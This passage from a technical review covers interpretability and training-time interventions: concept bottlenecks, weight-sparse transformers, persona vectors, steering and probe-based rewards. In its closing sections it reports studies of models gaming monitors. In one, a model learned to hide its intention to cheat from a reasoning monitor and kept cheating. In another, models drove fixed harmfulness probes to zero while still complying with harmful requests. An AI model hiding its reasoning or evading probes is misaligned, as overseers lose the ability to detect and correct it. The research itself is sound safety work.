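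*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the fault to the loss, which rewards a unit for predicting its concept but never penalises it for holding other information. The paper adds a penalty that pulls the unit's value towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. In the bone-spur example, the penalty would pull the unit's value towards −3 for all four patients, and the difference between healthy and ill patients would shrink.

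Other work changes the model's structure. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) replaces the single layer of concepts with a tree of small decisions, each with its own concepts. For image embeddings with $d$ dimensions, a single layer needs only on the order of $d$ random, meaningless concepts to keep the classes separable. A tree with $m$ decisions needs $m$ times as many, so it is harder for the tree to score well with meaningless concepts.

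To test for leakage, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives each training image the concept labels of another image and retrains the model. The labels then carry no information about the image or the answer, so a model that still answers well must get its information some other way. The paper's proposed model, which represents dependencies between concepts, showed no sign of leakage, but a model that obtains its concepts without human labels showed strong leakage.

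However, a low leakage score can be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, a concept embedding model 0.098 and an energy-based model 0.002. The energy-based model scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so there was little reason for information about the answer to leak into the concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary. If the list of concepts is incomplete, a model that uses nothing else cannot be accurate, and real lists are nearly always incomplete. What matters on this view is that the extra information stays separate from the part that a person edits. Espinosa Zarlenga encourages this with a further loss,

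$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\left[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\right],$$

which trains the model to answer correctly after somebody has set all its concepts to their true values.

The test used the bird data with only 22 of the attributes as concepts. A bottleneck without leakage classified species with 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 additional free units and the new loss reached 73.3%, and it predicted the 22 concepts about as well as the bottleneck and responded better to corrections. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted units for each species, while two models without leakage trained from different seeds shared 4.5.

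The overlap shows that the leaky model still uses the concepts in a familiar way. But the 26-point gain must come from information outside the 22 concepts, and many small weights can together determine a decision even if none of them is in the top five. A user can trust the effect of a correction in such a model more than a claim that the concepts explain the answer.

### Tying concepts to axes and image patches

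Concept whitening, proposed by Chen and colleagues in 2020, assigns concepts to some of a layer's axes and leaves the rest unlabelled, so information doesn't all have to pass through the concepts. It first transforms the activations so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Rotating these activations keeps them uncorrelated, so the method can then choose a rotation in which the examples of each concept have their largest values along that concept's axis.

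Mahinpei and colleagues trained a whitened network to tell whether a digit was below 4. The network had axes for the concepts "is a 1" and "is a 2" but none for "is a 3". The axes passed all three of the method's own purity tests, yet any of the three concepts could be predicted from any of the axes.

This is partly because uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. If $a$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, the correlation between $a$ and $a^2$ is zero, even though $a$ determines $a^2$. The purity tests also reduced each axis to one summary number per image, while the next layer received the axis's values at many positions.

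Another way to constrain an image network is to limit how much of the image each filter can use. In an ordinary convolutional network, a deep filter receives information from most of the photograph, so a unit for "red wing" can respond to the head or the background. BagNets are convolutional networks whose features each depend on one small square of pixels. Saralajew and colleagues applied separate weights to these features for each concept and took the concept's highest score over all positions. This lets one trace every score to the exact patch that produced it without an attribution map.

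They measured how well a linear classifier could name the species from the concept scores:

| Each feature sees | Training | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the image | concepts only | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | concepts only | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | concepts only | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | concepts only | 76.2 | 15.9 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | concepts and species | 70.6 | 55.0 |

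With patches of 33 pixels, species accuracy falls close to the level that the true attributes allow, so most of the excess in the first row came from information outside the patch, although other differences between the networks may explain part of the drop. Training the network on species as well raises species accuracy by 12 points and lowers concept accuracy by 20, which suggests that the units came to encode information useful for predicting species instead of the concepts they are named after.

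Locating each unit's strongest response also showed that it was often in the wrong place. After training with the usual species-wide labels, scores for head attributes peaked near the head 80% of the time, but scores for body attributes peaked near the body only 18% of the time. The head identifies the species best, so the network used it to predict the other attributes too. Labels for individual photographs raised the figure for the body to 46%, but the figures for tails and legs stayed below 10%.

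### Transformers with most weights at zero

Concept bottlenecks need a list of concepts, and nobody has a complete list for a general language model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI constrained the connections instead and let the network learn its own concepts. They trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

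Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many coordinates uses up more of the limited nonzero weights. The constraint also gives individual coordinates a meaning that they lack in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the stream's coordinate system would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

To test whether this helps, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performs well when everything outside it is frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicts text equally well. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

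One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and it needs only nine connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it decides which mark comes next.

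Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give the same average (0.1) as one open bracket in 10, so the circuit should mistake a long nested list for a short flat one. The complete model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size.

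A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. More complicated behaviour was also harder to interpret. The coordinates in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without already knowing the task.

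### Are the small circuits the real ones?

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, published in February 2026, Drori repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks. But the search for circuits could find circuits that the model doesn't use. Drori invented a task that no model would have learned, continuing the text with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the task with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

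Some nodes also played a different role in the extracted circuit than in the complete model. One distinguished questions from statements only in the circuit. In another test, the model had to refer back to the first of two people. All the examples used for the search contained one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by naming the sex opposite to the second person's. The search often returned such a circuit, which fails when both people have the same sex. The complete model was right in 81% of those cases, so it must have used another method.

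Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. A search that can delete any nodes may find deletions whose errors happen to cancel out. Drori's version also replaced deleted activations with zero instead of their average, which makes the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. The criticism therefore applies less directly to OpenAI's circuits, and the successful prediction about long lists supports at least one of them. But the criticism still weakens the comparison of circuit sizes, since a circuit's small size matters only if the model uses the circuit.

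In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) test one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They set the weight to zero, record where the model's predictions change, and prompt a language model for a short rule that describes those places. If the rule is good, restoring the weight only where the rule applies should undo most of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else should undo little.

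Suppose removing a weight raises the prediction loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies brings the increase down to 0.001, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else brings the increase down only to 0.008, those places account for 20%. The score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, so this weight scores 0.8, above the 0.75 needed to pass. The rule must also keep working on ten new samples of text.

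| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0 |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6 |
| Dense model with the same design and data | 1.5 |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters, dense | 0.4 |

The middle two rows are the best comparison because they differ only in sparsity. They show a sixfold improvement on a measure that doesn't depend on extracting circuits. Even so, at least 85% of the remaining weights in both sparse models have no short description that holds up. A rule, like the automatic labels for neurons, describes only the conditions under which a weight matters.

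Larger sparse models have followed, with milder constraints. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains transformers of about 416 million parameters to predict steps in mathematical proofs, with at most 90% of the weights set to zero.

### Constraining activations or attention instead

Weights are not the only thing that one can make sparse. Barez and colleagues describe the softmax linear unit, an activation function from 2022 that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

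$$\sigma(u) = u \odot \mathrm{softmax}(u).$$

The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Inputs of (4, 1, 1) become about (3.64, 0.05, 0.05), so the strongest neuron dominates. More neurons came to respond to only one concept each. But the weak activations still carried mixtures of many features, and the rescaling step that follows could amplify them again, so part of the superposition had moved to where it was harder to notice.

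Attention can be made sparse with much less compute. Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an already trained language model so that each attention head looks at only a few tokens. According to Barez and colleagues, performance stayed close to the original, and graphs of how features influence one another became simpler. This makes attention easier to follow but leaves the MLPs as they were.

### Does being easier to explain cost performance?

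Koh and colleagues trace the belief in a trade-off to early concept models, which performed worse than networks trained directly on the answer. They saw no such trade-off overall. That finding is hard to generalise, because later evidence suggests that much of the accuracy on birds probably didn't come from the concepts.

The two tasks differ in how complete their concepts are. Radiologists use the X-ray concepts directly when they assign the grade, so a model that predicts the grade from those concepts loses little accuracy. The bird attributes leave out much of what distinguishes the 200 species. When the list was cut to 22 attributes, a strict bottleneck was 26 points less accurate than a leaky one. The loss of accuracy depends on what the concepts omit, so a more complete list could reduce it.

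A bottleneck can help when conditions change. Koh and colleagues trained networks on images in which each bird species was pasted onto its own kind of background, then tested them with the backgrounds swapped. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. Each attribute belongs to several species and so appeared against several backgrounds in training, which made the background a less useful clue to the attribute. This advantage depends on the choice of concepts and on which conditions change.

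Making weight-sparse transformers wider, with the same number of nonzero weights, made them both more capable and easier to interpret, so capability and interpretability don't always conflict. But weight sparsity increases computation by a factor of 100 or more, which rules it out for the largest models. Sparse attention had only small drawbacks, and Cammarata's retrained image classifier had almost entirely interpretable neurons in its last layer without being any larger. However, these two approaches explain less of the network's computation.

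Developers may be able to avoid most of the disadvantages of sparse models by using them to explain only some of a dense model's behaviours. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They suggest training a sparse model this way on a narrow set of behaviours that matter for safety, such as deception or refusal, while keeping the dense model in use.

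## Can measurements of a representation guide training?

The repairs described so far mostly begin after a fault has appeared. Researchers can also use measurements of a representation to influence what a network learns in the first place, in three main ways:

- They score training examples before training and leave out those likely to cause harm.
- They change the network's activations during training and stop doing so afterwards.
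- They make a measurement part of the loss or reward.

These uses carry different risks. A score computed once before training stays fixed as the weights change, whereas including a measurement in the reward trains the weights to improve the measurement itself.

### Finding a direction for a character trait

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as "evil", sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe the procedure:

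1. Prompt a language model to answer questions that invite the trait, once with instructions to show the trait and once with instructions to avoid it.
2. Have a second model discard answers that don't follow the instructions.
3. Run the model under study on both sets of answers and average its activations over all the answer tokens.
4. Subtract one average from the other, $v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{anti-trait}}$, to get a vector for each layer.

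The vector is a difference of means, as in Goodfire's probe for reward hacking. According to Barez and colleagues, how far a model moved along the vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much its personality changed.

### Choosing the data

The vector can also help to predict such a change before any fine-tuning. For a prompt $x$ with the training answer $y$, Chen and colleagues compare $y$ with the answer $y'$ that the model would have given by itself:

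$$\text{projection difference} = v \cdot \big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big],$$

where $a$ is the activation. Here are two made-up examples for the "evil" vector:

| Training example | Projection of the training answer | Projection of the model's own answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A villain's speech that the user asked for | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A wrong solution to a maths problem | 1 | −1 | 2 |

A filter that used only the training answer would remove the speech, even though the model already writes such speeches on request and would learn little from this one. The maths example is plausible because, as *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) recounts, Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on invalid solutions to maths problems made it more "evil".

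*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tested such scores by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining. Each of the four datasets was half harmless and half bad, and the bad half contained insecure code, bad medical advice, strange opinions or mistakes in maths. Removing high-scoring examples generally reduced the trait. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an "evil" score near 1 on a scale from 0 to 100, and training on only a high-scoring subset gave a score about ten times as high.

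The faster methods were less reliable. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds using the training answers alone, 142 seconds using the projection difference, and about 1,160 seconds using influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how each example affects the trained model. On the maths mistakes, the fastest method sometimes failed completely, and the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions.

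Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on real conversations, 2–3% of which were toxic. Training on all of them raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the fastest method rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. That 5% setting was the best of the many they tried, and the difference in "evil" scores is small on a 100-point scale. The clearer result is that the model needed very little of the data to learn to follow instructions.

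A high score is still only a prediction, as Vetter and colleagues found with their stories about villains.

### Adding the trait while the model learns

Preventative steering, also from Chen and colleagues, adds a multiple of the persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. Adding the "evil" vector, for example, is meant to prevent fine-tuning from making the model more evil.

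Suppose that fitting some bad data requires a projection of 3 on the "evil" direction, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce 3. If steering adds 3 during training, the weights can stay as they are, and the projection returns to 0 when the steering stops. If steering adds 4, training has to lower the weights' contribution to −1. If steering subtracts 3 instead, the weights have to produce 6.

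A published experiment fits the last case. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites a study in which steering away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised broad misalignment from 24% to 51%, though with only one run per condition.

Grant and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5 7B on "evil" answers pushed activations further along the vector without steering, but pushed them back with steering. Removing the part of the gradient along the vector weakened steering's protection but did not eliminate it, so this push explains only part of the effect. Steering with a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place.

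With the vector added at twice its length, the results were:

| Fine-tuning data | Measure | No steering | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately "evil" answers | "evil" score, 0–100 | 34.3 | 1.3 |
| Extremely "evil" answers | "evil" score, 0–100 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| Extremely "evil" answers in capitals | text in capitals (%) | 99.4 | 50.8 |

The last row shows that the method also suppresses other things that the same examples teach. Writing in capitals is harmless, but the steered model learned it only half as well. Stronger steering prevented nearly all of the "evil" and also blocked the capitals.

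Preventative persona steering has little effect on general ability. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested a range of steering strengths on three models, for sycophancy and for hallucination. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 points across the strengths in any series. But the protection was incomplete, because hallucination scores were still 70 or above at the greatest strength.

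Steering also changed how often the models refused harmful requests. With the hallucination vector, the share of harmful requests that succeeded in one test fell from 61.0% to 22.0% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 72.3% to 4.4% on Qwen2.5 7B. Part of this improvement probably reversed damage from fine-tuning on the hallucination data, since models fine-tuned on the sycophancy data started at only 8.2% (Llama) and 20% (Qwen). With the sycophancy vector, the share on Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, but each figure comes from a single run. A stable MMLU score is therefore poor evidence that steering has no side effects on safety.

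### Removing a concept while the model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach. It projects the directions for an unwanted concept out of the residual stream throughout training, so the network has to fit the data without them.

Nadaf tested this kind of removal against emergent misalignment. Before any harmful training, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5 14B identical answers after instructions that described the speaker as reckless or as cautious, and used the differences in its activations to find a small set of "persona" directions. Removing these directions during fine-tuning on bad advice reduced the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

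However, the model also failed to learn the bad advice itself, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to 0. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, point out that anything that stops a model from learning, including a learning rate of zero, will prevent emergent misalignment. They therefore used data that taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as answering in French and giving reckless advice about extreme sports.

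On average across nine such tests, CAFT offered a worse trade-off between the two traits than the best alternatives. Preventative steering was among the better methods. Riché and colleagues' own method, which trains a removable add-on to supply the unwanted trait, did best. The uncertainty was large, and the ranking varied from test to test.

When Nadaf removed the persona directions from a model that was already misaligned, the misalignment fell by only 36%. The directions seem to matter more for learning the behaviour than for producing it afterwards.

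### Penalising selected features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, put a measurement into the loss. They first found SAE features that could cause misalignment in the original Llama 3.1 8B and reduce it in a misaligned version. For features that rise with misalignment, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2\Big].$$

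Here $z_k$ is the feature's activation in the model being trained, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model. If the original value is 1, a value of 1.5 gives a penalty of 0.25 and a value of 0.8 gives no penalty. A second term penalizes decreases in features whose activations fall with misalignment.

Across six kinds of harmful training data, the penalty cut emergent misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points. Performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14% relative to training without the penalty, so the models, unlike Nadaf's, still learned most of that task. But with much longer training, the broad misalignment came back. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that other features or layers had taken over the role of the penalised ones, so low readings on the chosen features no longer guaranteed good behaviour.

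### Probe readings as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, and checking the facts in a long answer is expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, all at Goodfire, used probes to train Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false statements:

1. Gemma answers questions that call for many facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labels the claims as supported or not.
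2. One probe learns to locate claims in Gemma's activations, and another learns to predict which claims are false.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma decides whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a response.
4. Two further probes, also trained on Gemini's labels, estimate whether a retraction or correction has dealt with the error. Their reading, multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance, is the reward.

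The two reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text, so changes inside the model being trained do not directly affect them.

After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer false statements than the original Gemma. This figure includes help from the probes, which still flag claims while the model runs and choose the best of 32 responses to each. Only 10 of the 58 points came from the trained model making fewer errors in its ordinary answers, while 13 came from fixing or retracting false claims and 35 from better text after a correction was inserted into the answer. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model produced roughly 31% fewer false statements, so about half of the benefit did not require the new training.

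The trained model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so its improvement did not come from making fewer claims. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by at most one point.

Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with Gemma's own 1-to-10 ratings of its responses. When they used the probes to choose among 256 responses from the untrained model, they got a successful one nearly 15 percentage points more often than when they used the ratings. Gemma's activations thus contained better information about the quality of its corrections than its ratings did. Computing the probe rewards for 300 steps cost about $3,800, while having Gemini check every response would have cost an estimated $344,000.

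To see whether the reward probes still worked after training, the team ran them on the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's. Choices based on either set of activations led to almost the same rates of successful corrections and retractions. This check used one training run, but it is the right kind because Gemini judged the results separately from the probes.

### When a measure becomes a target

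The main objection to rewarding a measurement is that training can change the network so that the measurement no longer tracks the behaviour. Developers would then lose a way to monitor the network as well as a training signal.

A related problem occurs with written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model learned to hide its intention and kept cheating. This finding concerns text, not activations, so it supports the general worry but doesn't show how probes behave.

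Prasad and colleagues address this problem by running the probes on a frozen copy of the model, so the trained model can affect the reward only through the text it writes. It could still learn to write text that misleads the probes, but the grades Gemini gave improved during training, so this apparently did not happen much. Gemini had also labelled the data for the probes, so the two could share mistakes, and the team audited samples by hand to check. They acknowledge that more training could change the result.

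Freezing only the probe gives much weaker protection, because its input activations can still change. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the penalty from fixed harmfulness probes fell to zero, while the models' score for complying with harmful requests stayed above 0.40. Continuously updating the probes worked better. Training against updated dishonesty probes made models more honest without making them less useful.

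Developers can also keep some probes out of the reward and use them only for checking. The probes that flagged false claims in Prasad and colleagues' system were never part of the reward. On the trained model, with corrections inserted, 85% of the claims these probes flagged were false, and they flagged 56% of all false claims. A held-out probe is most useful if it is trained on different data or a different layer, since two probes that rely on the same direction could fail together.

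The most cautious option is not to train on the measurements. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) fixes its trait directions before fine-tuning and then tracks the model's position along them at every checkpoint. Goodfire plans to use its reward-hacking probes to find and fix broken environments, which also keeps the measurements out of the reward. But developers who keep changing the environments until the measurements look good are still selecting for good measurements.

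Training can shift a probe's scores even when the reward doesn't include the probe. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe for whether a problem's answer could be derived, using a model before reinforcement learning, and applied it unchanged afterwards. In ten runs from one starting model, the probe still ranked problems well, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.99. But the average score for problems without a derivable answer was now between +2 and +13, and any positive score counts as "derivable", so the original cutoff would have misclassified many of these problems. Anyone who uses a probe to monitor a model during training needs fresh labelled examples to reset the cutoff.

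Barez and colleagues propose a cycle in which developers set an acceptable range for a quantity, monitor the quantity, intervene when it leaves that range, and check that the problem doesn't return. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but no published system runs the whole cycle at scale.
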